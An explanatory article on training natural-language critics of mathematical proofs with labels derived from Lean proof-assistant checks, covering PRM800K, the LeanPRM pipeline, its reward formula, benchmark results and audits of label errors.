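# Machine-checked proofs as ground truth for training natural-language critics

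## What is a natural-language critic, and what does a proof assistant check?

A natural-language critic is a model that reads an argument in ordinary prose and judges whether it is sound and, if not, where it first goes wrong and what the mistake is. The critics discussed here are large language models, and most of the arguments they learn from are mathematical. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that accepts a proof only if it is written in a formal language and every step follows by fixed logical rules. Its verdicts do not depend on anyone's opinion, human or model. Since about 2025, researchers have tried to use those verdicts to train critics. They pair prose with formal proofs, record which steps the proof assistant accepts, and train a critic on the prose and the record.

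The demand for critics comes from the amount of mathematics that AI systems now write. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, fewer than half of them with any Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. OpenAI's mathematicians and outside readers have limited time to check them, and by mid-November three papers without Lean code had been retracted because of a sign error. Checking this much work is one problem for scalable oversight, which covers methods of supervising AI systems on work that their overseers cannot reliably judge unaided. Proposed methods include debate between two models and critics that point a human reader to the weak step.

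### Verdict, location and reason

A critic produces a critique, which is complete when it gives a verdict (sound or not), a location (the first bad step) and a reason. The verdict and the location are easy to define. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the system a problem p and a proof π = (s₁, …, sₙ), and it outputs either the word "correct" or the index k of the earliest step that makes the proof unreliable. They measure binary accuracy, which is whether the system tells valid proofs from invalid ones, and exact accuracy, which also requires the right step. The reason is harder to score because it is free text, and two critics can flag the same step on different grounds.

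A very short proof is enough to show all three parts.

Theorem: if x and y are real numbers and x² = y², then |x| = |y|.

1. x² = y², so x = y.
2. So |x| = |y|.

The theorem is true, and step 2 would be fine if x = y. Step 1 is false: take x = 1 and y = −1. A good critique would read roughly like this:

> The proof is not sound. The first error is in step 1, because equal squares do not imply equal numbers. For example, 1 and −1 have the same square. x² = y² implies only that x = y or x = −y. In either case |x| = |y|, so the theorem is still true and only step 1 needs repair.

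The last two sentences of that critique go beyond finding the fault, and they seem to require a partly separate skill. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes a critic that, after a first stage of training, detects an error but gives such a poor suggestion that the model revising the answer still gets it wrong. A second stage of training fixed the advice in that example. Of 600 critiques sampled from the finished critic, 96.2% judged the answer correctly, and GPT-4o rated 93.3% "high-quality". However, the sample included only critiques that had already led to a successful correction, which favors high scores.

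People also prefer some critiques for reasons other than accuracy. The evaluators in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) explained their preferences by choosing among accuracy, thoroughness, clarity and constructiveness. A proof assistant can help with accuracy but is of little use for the other three.

### Why labels are the bottleneck

Training a critic requires arguments for which at least part of the right critique is already known. For a school problem with a numerical answer, a script can check the final number against the answer key. This doesn't work for a proof, because its conclusion is already stated in the theorem. The flawed proof above ends with |x| = |y|, and so does every correct proof of the same theorem. Since a proof has no final answer to check, the labels have to go on its steps, and *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026)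 uses Lean to label the steps of prose proofs.

A model that learns from step labels is a process reward model, or PRM. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines PRMs as reward models trained to output a score at every step of a chain of reasoning. An outcome reward model learns only whether the whole solution came out right. A PRM is thus a critic that mostly identifies where the errors are, usually without explaining them.

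The best-known set of step labels is PRM800K, released by OpenAI with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). It holds about 800,000 human labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea. For the comparison with outcome models, the team used labels only up to the first incorrect step. The resulting PRM estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution, so ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60.

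Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models by having each pick one solution from many candidates. The PRM's picks had the right final answer on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, beating both an outcome model and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. On questions from recent AP and AMC exams, the PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The two reward models were trained on different data, so the gap between them may not be due to step labels alone. In a smaller experiment on identical data, with the large PRM replacing human labelers, step labels also gave better results.

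Recent work uses PRM800K mainly as a baseline, but two things about how it was built still matter. First, people labeled its steps. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) calls expert labeling of every step "prohibitively expensive at scale", and that is for problems far easier than research mathematics, where only a handful of people may be able to judge a given step. Second, the dataset relied on an answer key to find its most useful mistakes, even though its labels were for steps. To avoid wasting labelers' time on silly mistakes, Lightman and colleagues showed them mostly "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which their PRM at the time rated highly although the final answer was wrong. Proofs have no such key, and without one, as Lightman and colleagues point out, judging a solution amounts to finding its first mistake.

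### How a proof assistant works

A formal proof is one that somebody, in practice a computer, has checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. That is the definition in Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Hales led the effort to formalize the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, a job of about 20 work-years. Several proof assistants exist. Lean is the most popular among mathematicians, and in Lean the theorem about squares looks like this:

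```lean
import Mathlib

theorem abs_eq_of_squares (x y : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 = y ^ 2) : |x| = |y| := by
  exact (sq_eq_sq_iff_abs_eq_abs x y).mp h
```

The formal statement runs from `theorem` to `:=`. It introduces real numbers x and y, assumes that their squares are equal, names this assumption `h`, and states the claim after the last colon. The proof comes after `by`. The line `import Mathlib` loads Lean's mathematical library, which by Hales's count has nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code. Any proof can use anything in it. This one uses the lemma that a² = b² exactly when |a| = |b|, which LeanSearch lists under *Mathlib.Algebra.Order.Ring.Abs*. The suffix `.mp` selects the left-to-right direction.

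During a proof, Lean tracks the proof state, which consists of the assumptions available at that point and the goal that remains. Here the initial assumptions are x, y and `h`, and the goal is |x| = |y|. A tactic is a command that turns one proof state into another. De Moura, who created Lean, compares this in a talk (*Lean*, 2026) to a game in which the goals and assumptions are the board and the tactics are the moves. The proof above uses one tactic, `exact`, which supplies the finished argument.

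Lean processes each tactic through elaboration, in which it matches the tactic against the library, fills in the details the author left out, and works out which subgoals remain. This produces a proof term, a complete but usually unreadable record of the argument. In Lean's logic a statement is a type and its proof is a term of that type, so a small program called the kernel checks the proof by checking that the term has the right type. Tactics can be complicated, buggy or written by an AI system without, in principle, making the check less reliable, because the kernel examines the proof term they produce.

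The flawed proof goes into Lean step by step:

```lean
theorem flawed (x y : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 = y ^ 2) : |x| = |y| := by
  have step1 : x = y := by
    sorry
  rw [step1]
```

The keyword `have` states an intermediate claim, and `rw` rewrites x as y, which leaves the trivial goal |y| = |y|. The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean compiles the file with a warning, much as a reader might grant a step for the sake of argument. Step 2 passes. Nothing can take the place of `sorry`, however, because the claim it covers is false, and Lean can prove that too:

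```lean
example : ¬ ∀ x y : ℝ, x ^ 2 = y ^ 2 → x = y := by
  intro h
  have bad : (1 : ℝ) = -1 := h 1 (-1) (by norm_num)
  norm_num at bad
```

These lines assume that numbers with equal squares are always equal, apply the assumption to 1 and −1, and derive the false statement 1 = −1. This refutes the assumption, which a failed proof attempt cannot do. If someone replaces `sorry` with a tactic and Lean reports an error, they learn only that this tactic did not close this goal. The step could be correct and the error caused by a misspelled lemma name.

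Isabelle does the same job with a different design. Lean stores the proof term so that independent programs can recheck it. In Isabelle, a theorem belongs to a protected data type whose values only the rules of inference can create, so the system doesn't need to keep the proof after running it. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, defends that choice and regards stored proofs as a useless burden. Z3, another program by de Moura, is a solver, not a proof assistant. A user gives it a formula, and it searches for values that make the formula true. Given "x² = y² and x ≠ y", it can return a pair such as 1 and −1. If no such values exist, it may be able to prove that, but it sometimes fails to reach an answer on harder questions. Users don't write tactics, and Z3 has no library on the scale of Mathlib.

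### What acceptance does and does not certify

When Lean accepts a theorem, the kernel has accepted a proof of that exact formal statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Users still have to check the axioms, because `sorry` uses a special axiom, `sorryAx`, from which anything follows. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a page of The Lean Language Reference, warns that the editor still shows check marks next to a theorem when the `sorry` is in an earlier result it depends on. The command `#print axioms` reveals the dependency by listing every axiom the theorem relies on. For an ordinary finished proof, it should list at most the three standard axioms `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. For `flawed`, which depends on `sorry`, the list would include `sorryAx`.

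The kernel is also software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple procedure on whole numbers. The file contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. De Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the file exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug there. The Lean developers had a fix an hour after the report.

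De Moura argues that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs and an outdated checker. Paulson, writing two days before de Moura's postmortem, was more doubtful, saying he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Lean's developers have since added more kernels. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), one of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof of its own consistency and rechecks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Kernel bugs are probably a minor worry for training labels, since the Collatz bug could be reached only by sending declarations directly to the kernel, bypassing Lean's ordinary front end.

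The bigger gap is between the formal text and the prose. A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives the example of a two-line Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and every n ≥ 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. The definition still compiles, but any proof of it would fail. The mismatch can be much larger. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

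Such mismatches matter more as people stop writing the formal text themselves and rely on autoformalization, the automatic translation of mathematics from prose into a formal language. *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Lu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes early systems that adapted neural machine translation to Mizar, an older proof assistant, and work from 2022 onward that prompted language models to write Isabelle and Lean. Hales calls autoformalization a practical reality as of 2026, citing Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and runs to 13 million lines of Lean.

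Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two goals that often go by the same name. The first, easier goal is to get some formal proof of a theorem already stated in Lean, using the prose proof as a guide. The second is to translate the text itself, including its definitions and arguments, so that the formal version makes the same claims for the same reasons. Achieving the first goal does not show that the original prose was correct.

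The theorem about squares shows why this matters for critics. The Lean proof of `abs_eq_of_squares` is correct, but it does not involve the claim x = y. A labeler who asked only whether Lean can prove the theorem would mark the flawed prose proof as sound, and a critic trained on that label would learn to accept the mistake. Wang and colleagues make the point generally that if a prose proof goes from a to b and from b to c, a formal proof that a implies c does not establish either step.

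### Training a prover and training a critic

Most of the AI research that uses proof assistants trains provers rather than critics. A prover writes formal proofs, and its reward comes directly from the proof assistant's check. For example, *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) trains a model that receives a formal statement and writes tactics, with no prose at any stage. Lean reports whether the whole proof went through and, if it did not, which tactic failed first. The training then gives that tactic and all later ones a lower score than the ones before it. On MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems in formal language, this method raised one prover's success rate from 56.7% to 59.2% with 64 attempts per problem. On ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, the same comparison showed no gain.

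A critic reads and writes prose. In Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' design, Lean runs once, before training, to build the labeled data, and the critic is never given Lean code during training or afterwards. A prover can be wrong nine times out of ten and still be useful, because the proof assistant's kernel rejects the nine failures. No kernel checks the critic's verdict on a new proof. That verdict is a model's opinion, and it matches the proof assistant's exactness only as far as the critic learned to in training. In exchange, the critic can read arguments that nobody has formalized.

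Provers and critics often learn by the same algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO does not need the second model that older methods train to predict the expected reward. For each problem, the model being trained writes a group of G responses. Each response i gets a reward rᵢ and an advantage Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r), where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change the model, and a penalty keeps the model close to where it started. For example, suppose a critic writes eight critiques of the flawed proof about squares. Two flag step 1 and get a reward of 1, and six pass the proof and get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the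 standard deviation about 0.43, so the two correct critiques each get an advantage of about 1.7 and the other six about −0.6. If all eight had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the critic would learn nothing from that proof. If the stored label had wrongly called the proof sound, the advantages would have had the same sizes but opposite signs, and training would have made the critic more likely to miss the error.

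## How can Lean label the steps of a proof written in prose?

Lean cannot read prose, so it can label a sentence only if that sentence is paired with a piece of formal proof. Creating these pairs by translating finished proofs is slow and normally takes an expert. LeanPRM, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues released in October 2026, avoids this translation by having a model write both versions together, one sentence and one line of Lean at a time. When Lean rejects a line, the sentence paired with it is labeled "incorrect". An earlier project called FoVer trained critics on labels for purely formal reasoning rather than for prose.

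### Writing each proof twice

The pipeline starts from about 17,800 theorem statements already written in Lean, so nobody has to formalize the problems. Most come from two public collections, NuminaMath-LEAN and Lean-Workbook. The statements cover algebra, inequalities, number theory and existence problems, with a little calculus and combinatorics. From NuminaMath-LEAN, the team took only problems that a Gemini model had rated hard, and many attempts at these fail.

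For each statement, a single call to Claude Sonnet 5 (or Claude Opus 4.8, for an earlier subset) returns a numbered proof in which every step has a sentence and a line of Lean. For example, to prove that 2t ≤ 1 + t² for every real t, the first sentence states that (t − 1)² cannot be negative, and its Lean line proves this with a library lemma. Three more steps expand the square, substitute the result and rearrange.

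The prompt requires each sentence to match one line of Lean, and the sentences in order to read as a proof that a mathematician could follow without any Lean. It also discourages proving the main argument with one powerful automated tactic, because a single line would then correspond to several sentences and Lean would not check them separately. Matching the Lean line by line while keeping the proof natural to read is hard, and the prose is awkward in places as a result. For example, one proof of a 1985 Olympiad problem opens with a sentence about reasoning classically and using decidability freely, which is a remark about Lean that few people would put in a written proof.

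The model writing the proof never sees Lean's output, because it would then fix its mistakes or give up, and the errors worth labeling would disappear. The prompt always asks for a real proof and never for a mistake, though it tells the model that a mathematically wrong attempt is acceptable. Other datasets insert errors deliberately. For PRMBench, for example, a language model adds mistakes to correct solutions from PRM800K. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *Hard2Verify* that such mistakes may not resemble the ones models make naturally.

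Results from one of LeanPRM's filters suggest that blindness matters. The filter removes an incorrect proof if the wording of its faulty step reveals the error, with phrases such as "unjustified" or "does not follow". It removed 55.2% of the incorrect proofs from an earlier "joint" procedure and only 2.3% of those from the blind one. A critic trained on the joint proofs could have done well just by looking for such phrases. A few proofs with revealing wording still got past the filter. One training proof has to find arbitrarily large numbers n with a certain property, but it proposes n = 1 and then describes its own claim as "the weak point of this attempted construction".

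### Sorting the failures

Lean then compiles the frozen proof. Since each sentence has its own line, a compilation error can be traced to one sentence. Every step before the first failure is labeled "correct", and the failing step and all later ones are labeled "incorrect". Kim and Yun used the same first-failure signal to train provers, where a failed line is an error in the prover's own output. It is less clear what a failed line means when the labels are used to train a critic of prose.

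One attempt in the original pool proves that if d divides n, then 2ᵈ − 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1. Its third step uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, which is true and is what the proof needs. Lean rejected the formal version of this step because it named the library lemma in a form that the installed version of Mathlib did not accept. This is a formalization-side failure: the mathematics is sound, but the formal encoding is at fault. If the prose step kept the label "incorrect", training would push a critic to object to a good step.

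To catch such cases, a second model call reads the statement, the proof and the compiler output and chooses one of four verdicts:

- **Correct:** the proof compiled and the prose matches it.
- **Reasoning error:** the mathematics is false, unjustified or incomplete. The model names the first bad step and gives it an error class.
- **Repair:** the fault is mechanical, such as a misplaced parenthesis. The model gets one attempt to patch the Lean, without changing the mathematics or even swapping a tactic, and the proof stays only if the patched version compiles.
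- **Discard:** the statement is ill-posed, the output is malformed, or the prose and the Lean describe different mathematics.

When an argument simply stops before reaching its conclusion, the last step takes the blame.

The labels therefore depend only partly on Lean, which checks whether a proof compiles. A language model judges whether the sentences match the lines of Lean code and whether a failure to compile reflects a mathematical error, and its mistakes go directly into the training data.

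The model sorts errors into ten classes. Six are mathematical: unjustified assumptions, invalid inequality bounds, wrong witnesses or constructions, missing cases or side conditions, false algebraic identities, and errors in modular arithmetic or divisibility. The other four concern the formalization: misapplied library lemmas, rewrites applied in the wrong direction, automated tactics that cannot close the goal, and a catch-all class. After an audit, the team dropped every proof whose first failure was in one of these four classes.

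The pipeline labeled 13,940 proofs. Removing duplicates, empty proofs, and proofs with stray Lean vocabulary or confessions left 13,007, and dropping the formalization-side failures left 10,634. Of these, 6,370 are correct and 4,264 are incorrect. They have 152,005 labeled steps, about 14 per proof, and no human labeled any of them. The Lean checks were a little loose, since one training proof labeled correct contains an explicit `sorry`.

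About 75% of the proofs from NuminaMath are incorrect, compared with 6% of those from Lean-Workbook, the other main source, so a critic could guess the verdict from the style of the problem. To prevent this, the team repeated proofs with the rarer verdict within each source until it had equal numbers of correct and incorrect proofs, which turned 10,264 training proofs into 17,670 rows. The drawback is that the critic sees the same few incorrect Lean-Workbook proofs many times.

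### Rewarding the critic

The critic reads the theorem and the numbered sentences, reasons in writing, labels every step and gives an overall verdict. Its reward is

r = 0.7 · R_step + 0.3 · (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0).

R_step measures how well the critic's step labels match the stored labels, which are treated as the ground truth. For a proof that contains an error, R_step = R_c · R_i, where R_c is the share of correct steps that the critic labels correct and R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. For a fully correct proof, R_step is 1 if the critic accepts every step and 0 otherwise. An answer gets 0 if it is malformed or its verdict contradicts its own step labels.

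Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues work through a proof of six steps. Step 5 asserts without justification that conjugation by y leaves x unchanged, so steps 5 and 6 are incorrect. A critic that flags only step 6 has R_c = 1 and R_i = 1/2, which makes R_step 0.5. Its verdict, "incorrect", is right, so r = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. The same formula gives the reward for other answers:

| Steps flagged | R_c | R_i | Reward |
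|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.825 |
| 6 only | 1 | 1/2 | 0.65 |
| All six | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the two shares stops the critic from earning most of the reward with one constant answer on a proof like this. Oddly, it also means that a critic here loses less by objecting one step too early than one step too late, and that a critic that flags only step 5, the actual mistake, gets the same 0.65 as one that flags only step 6. The formula doesn't depend on the reason the critic writes down.

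### The comparison with PRM800K

The main experiment uses Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained one copy on LeanPRM and another on the human labels of PRM800K. Both used the same recipe and 500 updates. They trained a third copy to solve NuminaMath problems, with a reward for the right final answer, to test whether practice at solving is enough to make a critic. Each update used 64 proofs, so each critic was trained on 32,000 proofs, or about three passes over LeanPRM and less than half a pass over PRM800K.

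One of the five test benchmarks, LeanPRM-Bench, consists of 200 proofs held out from the same pipeline, half correct and half incorrect. A critic gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly, so a critic that accepted every step would score 50%.

Hard2Verify uses human graders instead. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 answers to recent Olympiad-level problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematically trained annotators spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in these answers. They graded strictly, marking a true claim wrong if it lacked enough support. Hard2Verify scores critics by balanced accuracy, the average of a critic's accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on incorrect ones.

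*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 model-written solutions to 30 Olympiad-style problems, graded from 0 to 7 by human experts. The LeanPRM team counted only fully correct solutions as correct and again measured balanced accuracy. On PRMBench, they measured how often a critic finds the first planted error.

The last benchmark, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), has 3,400 solutions to problems that range from grade school to Olympiad level and mostly have short answers. Experts marked the earliest error, if any, in each solution. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones.

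| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained to solve | PRM800K labels | LeanPRM labels | Four commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 48.3 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 71.7–80.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 33.6 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 81.0–86.0 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 52.4 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 80.7–85.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 41.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 47.1–48.6 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 79.8–84.9 |

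The commercial models, which the team prompted without further training, are OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

LeanPRM training gives the best results on four of the five benchmarks. Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench deserve the most weight because humans labeled their proofs and other models wrote them. The leads of 9.7 and 9.4 points on these two show that the critic learned something about mathematical prose in general, not only patterns specific to this pipeline. The lead on PRMBench is smaller but surprising, because PRMBench is built from PRM800K solutions. The model trained to solve problems improved its final-answer accuracy on its own validation problems from 30.0% to 47.5%, but it judged proofs no better than before.

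The gains over the untrained model are harder to interpret. Random guessing scores 50 on balanced accuracy, but the untrained model scores 37.1 on Hard2Verify. This suggests that much of its trouble is with the format, since the scoring script counts answers it cannot parse as wrong. Pandit and colleagues tested the untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with their own prompt and up to 32,000 tokens of output, and it scored 77.6. In the LeanPRM setup, the same model scored 52.4 before training and only 66.7 after it. So training probably raises scores on this benchmark partly by teaching the model to answer in the required format. This matters less for the comparison with PRM800K, because both critics were trained on the same format.

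On ProcessBench, LeanPRM training barely changed the score, and the PRM800K critic leads by 8.1 points. PRM800K has an advantage there because its short competition solutions resemble those in the test. The labeling rules also differ. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity, while a LeanPRM critic learns to flag the first step without adequate justification, even if the step is true. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this difference in rules accounts for most of the gap. In a longer training run, the number of flags placed before the human-marked error rose from 158 to 236 to 379 over three successive checkpoints, which fits their explanation. However, the training data changed between the first two checkpoints, and nobody has read the early flags to see whether they are reasonable.

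#### Picking the best of sixteen

A critic can also help choose among several proofs of the same theorem. The team repeatedly drew 16 graded proofs of an IMO-GradingBench problem. The critic picked one that it accepted, or a random one if it accepted none. The LeanPRM critic's pick was fully correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for random selection and 33.2% for the PRM800K critic. The PRM800K critic accepted about 79% of all proofs, although only 30% were correct, so its picks were close to random.

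A gain of 3.5 points is small for a critic with a balanced accuracy of 66.4. If it were equally accurate on good and bad proofs, and on every problem, about 46% of the proofs it accepted from the whole pool would be correct. The gain may be small because many problems have almost only good or almost only bad proofs, which leaves little to choose between. The critic could also be partly distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, which would raise its accuracy over the whole benchmark without helping it compare two proofs of the same theorem. The published averages are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

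#### Model size

Training improved the scores of all three model sizes on LeanPRM-Bench, Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench. On LeanPRM-Bench, the 0.6-billion-parameter model rose from 22.7 to 54.0, the 4-billion model from 48.2 to 74.7 and the 8-billion model from 45.7 to 75.0. Learning the format could help the smallest model most, because before training it produced well-formed labels for fewer than one proof in five on three of the benchmarks. After training, the 8-billion model did almost no better than the 4-billion one. Training changed the 8-billion model's scores on ProcessBench and PRMBench by at most 0.4 points. A larger model might need more data or longer training, but the labels could also be limiting the scores.

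### How many labels are wrong?

To check the labels, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge samples of the data without seeing the labels. In the first audit, it read 100 proofs drawn from the pool before the formalization-side failures were removed, and gave a usable answer for 99. Of the 52 proofs labeled correct, it disputed the label of one. Of the 47 labeled incorrect, it found an error in 27 and none in the other 20.

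In a second audit, the judge checked individual steps, 30 for each of six error classes. The pipeline had marked each step as the first error, and the judge decided whether it was true and adequately justified. The judge's prompt included the fact that a proof checker had flagged the step, which if anything should have made the judge more likely to reject it.

| Class of first error | Judged sound | Share of incorrect proofs in the pool |
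|---|---|---|
| Wrong rewrite direction (formalization-side) | 28 of 30 | 2.7% |
| Theorem misapplication (formalization-side) | 26 of 30 | 9.2% |
| Other (formalization-side) | 26 of 30 | 9.5% |
| Automation misuse (formalization-side) | 23 of 30 | 13.4% |
| Unjustified assumption (mathematical) | 13 of 30 | 21.3% |
| Invalid inequality bound (mathematical) | 13 of 30 | 11.3% |

The team dropped the formalization-side classes because of this audit. The last two rows are more worrying because those proofs are still in the corpus. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute most of the sound steps in those rows to Lean lines that failed for formal reasons and that the second model misread as mathematical errors.

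If the rate of 13 in 30 held for all 4,264 incorrect proofs, about 1,850 of them would have a sound step marked as the first error. The later steps in those proofs are also labeled "incorrect", so one wrong flag can produce many wrong labels. The sample is too small for a precise figure. Pooling the two audited classes gives 26 of 60, with a 95% interval of about 32% to 56%, or roughly 1,350 to 2,400 proofs. These classes also cover only about half of the remaining incorrect proofs. Nobody audited the other four mathematical classes, and if those had no bad labels, the total would fall to around 940.

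All of this depends on one judge model, Claude Opus 5, which scores 81.0 on Hard2Verify and so is wrong about a fair number of difficult proofs. It may also be too lenient. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker critics fail mainly by accepting nearly everything, and in their case study an open-weight critic accepted claims that human graders had rejected as unsupported. A lenient judge would make the labels look worse than they are. Claude models also wrote the proofs, and a judge from the same family may share their blind spots.

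#### A label that seems to be off by one

One published example, a 1985 Olympiad problem, shows how a bad label can look like a success. The problem is to prove that among any 1,985 distinct natural numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, there are four whose product is a perfect fourth power. Only nine primes are below 26, so each number has one of 2⁹ = 512 parity patterns, which record whether each prime appears to an odd or an even power. Two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a perfect square.

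Step 5 of the proof is the claim that any n such numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs with matching patterns. The argument is by induction. As long as more than 512 numbers remain, two of them share a pattern, so we can set that pair aside and repeat. Lean failed at this step, and the step is labeled an unjustified assumption. None of the four commercial models matched the label, but a LeanPRM critic from the longer training run did. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues present this as a case that the critic got right and the commercial models got wrong.

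The induction in step 5 is valid as written, however. The error is in the Lean line, which identifies each pair by the square root of its product. Two different pairs can have the same product, so there may be fewer roots than pairs, and the induction no longer guarantees the count. This error first appears in the prose at step 6, which switches from counting pairs to counting roots. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both placed the first error at step 6, which seems correct for the prose. The trained critic's answer matched a label that fits only the Lean.

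LeanPRM-Bench contains this proof, and its labels come from the same process as the training data. If those labels put the error in the wrong place in 13 of every 30 incorrect proofs, a critic that judged the mathematics perfectly would score only about 78. The four commercial models score between 71.7 and 80.3. The critic from the longer run, which had 1,582 updates on a changing mix of data, scores 78.7 and beats three of them, but it trails all four on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench. We would expect roughly this pattern if it had learned some quirks of Lean's labels along with the mathematics. The benchmark's conventions also affect the scores. In another of its proofs, the argument stops after defining a sum, and the label marks that last, harmless definition as the error. All four commercial models accepted every step of that proof.

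### Why rejections are less reliable than acceptances

The judge disputed 2% of the "correct" labels in the first audit and 43% of the "incorrect" ones. A higher rate for "incorrect" labels follows from how Lean works. A proof is labeled "correct" only if every line compiles into a proof term that the kernel accepts. A false sentence can be labeled "correct" only if its Lean line proves something else or leaves a gap with `sorry`, and the second model fails to catch the problem. One failed tactic is enough for an "incorrect" label, and tactics fail for many reasons unrelated to truth. *MathAdv* (2026), a study of theorem provers, compared failed and successful Lean proofs and found that many of the failures begin with a reasonable idea but break on a missing step, an unsuitable tactic or a lemma that does not exist.

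Human experts have found the same asymmetry in a classroom. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates students' linear algebra proofs into Lean and gives feedback in prose. Researchers who knew the course reviewed 137 proof attempts from 23 study sessions. The system reported an error in 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs and rejected 40 of 1,020 correct steps. It passed only one wrong step, which it had misclassified as a restatement of a known fact and never sent to the prover.

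These rates don't apply directly to LeanPRM. Guo and colleagues used fast, fairly weak models to prove each step, with a small library of lemmas built around the expected solutions, so an unusual but valid approach could easily fail. They also counted only steps that the system had translated faithfully. Translation into Lean changed the meaning of 22 of the students' 117 wrong steps, often by correcting them. A step that Lean accepts can be trusted only if the formal line makes the same claim as the sentence, and LeanPRM relies on a model to check that.

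### What wrong labels do to training

The damage from wrong labels depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and found that random errors mostly slow learning down. If a checker randomly rewards a share ρ⁺ of bad answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of good ones, the learning signal is multiplied by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. Learning still goes in the right direction as long as J is above zero.

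This allows a rough estimate of J for LeanPRM. If equal numbers of proofs are labeled correct and incorrect, with error rates of 2% and 43%, about 22.5% of the proofs have a wrong label. Each wrong label rewards a bad answer and rejects a good one, so J is about 1 − 2 × 0.225, or 0.55. The signal is weaker but still usable. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% without flips. Human labels also contain errors, with about 20% of those in PRM800K wrong, according to the review.

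The imbalance between the two kinds of labeling error does not seem to matter much. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) reports that a critic kept about 96% of its ProcessBench score when 20% of the solutions labeled correct in its training data contained errors. This is only partly reassuring, because LeanPRM's noise is of the opposite kind, with sound work labeled as flawed. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied the two kinds of error separately in a programming task. Peak reward was 0.896 when half of the correct programs were rejected and 0.878 when half of the wrong ones were accepted, with the opposite error at 5% in both cases. These results come mostly from a single random seed and give no general reason to prefer one kind of error over the other.

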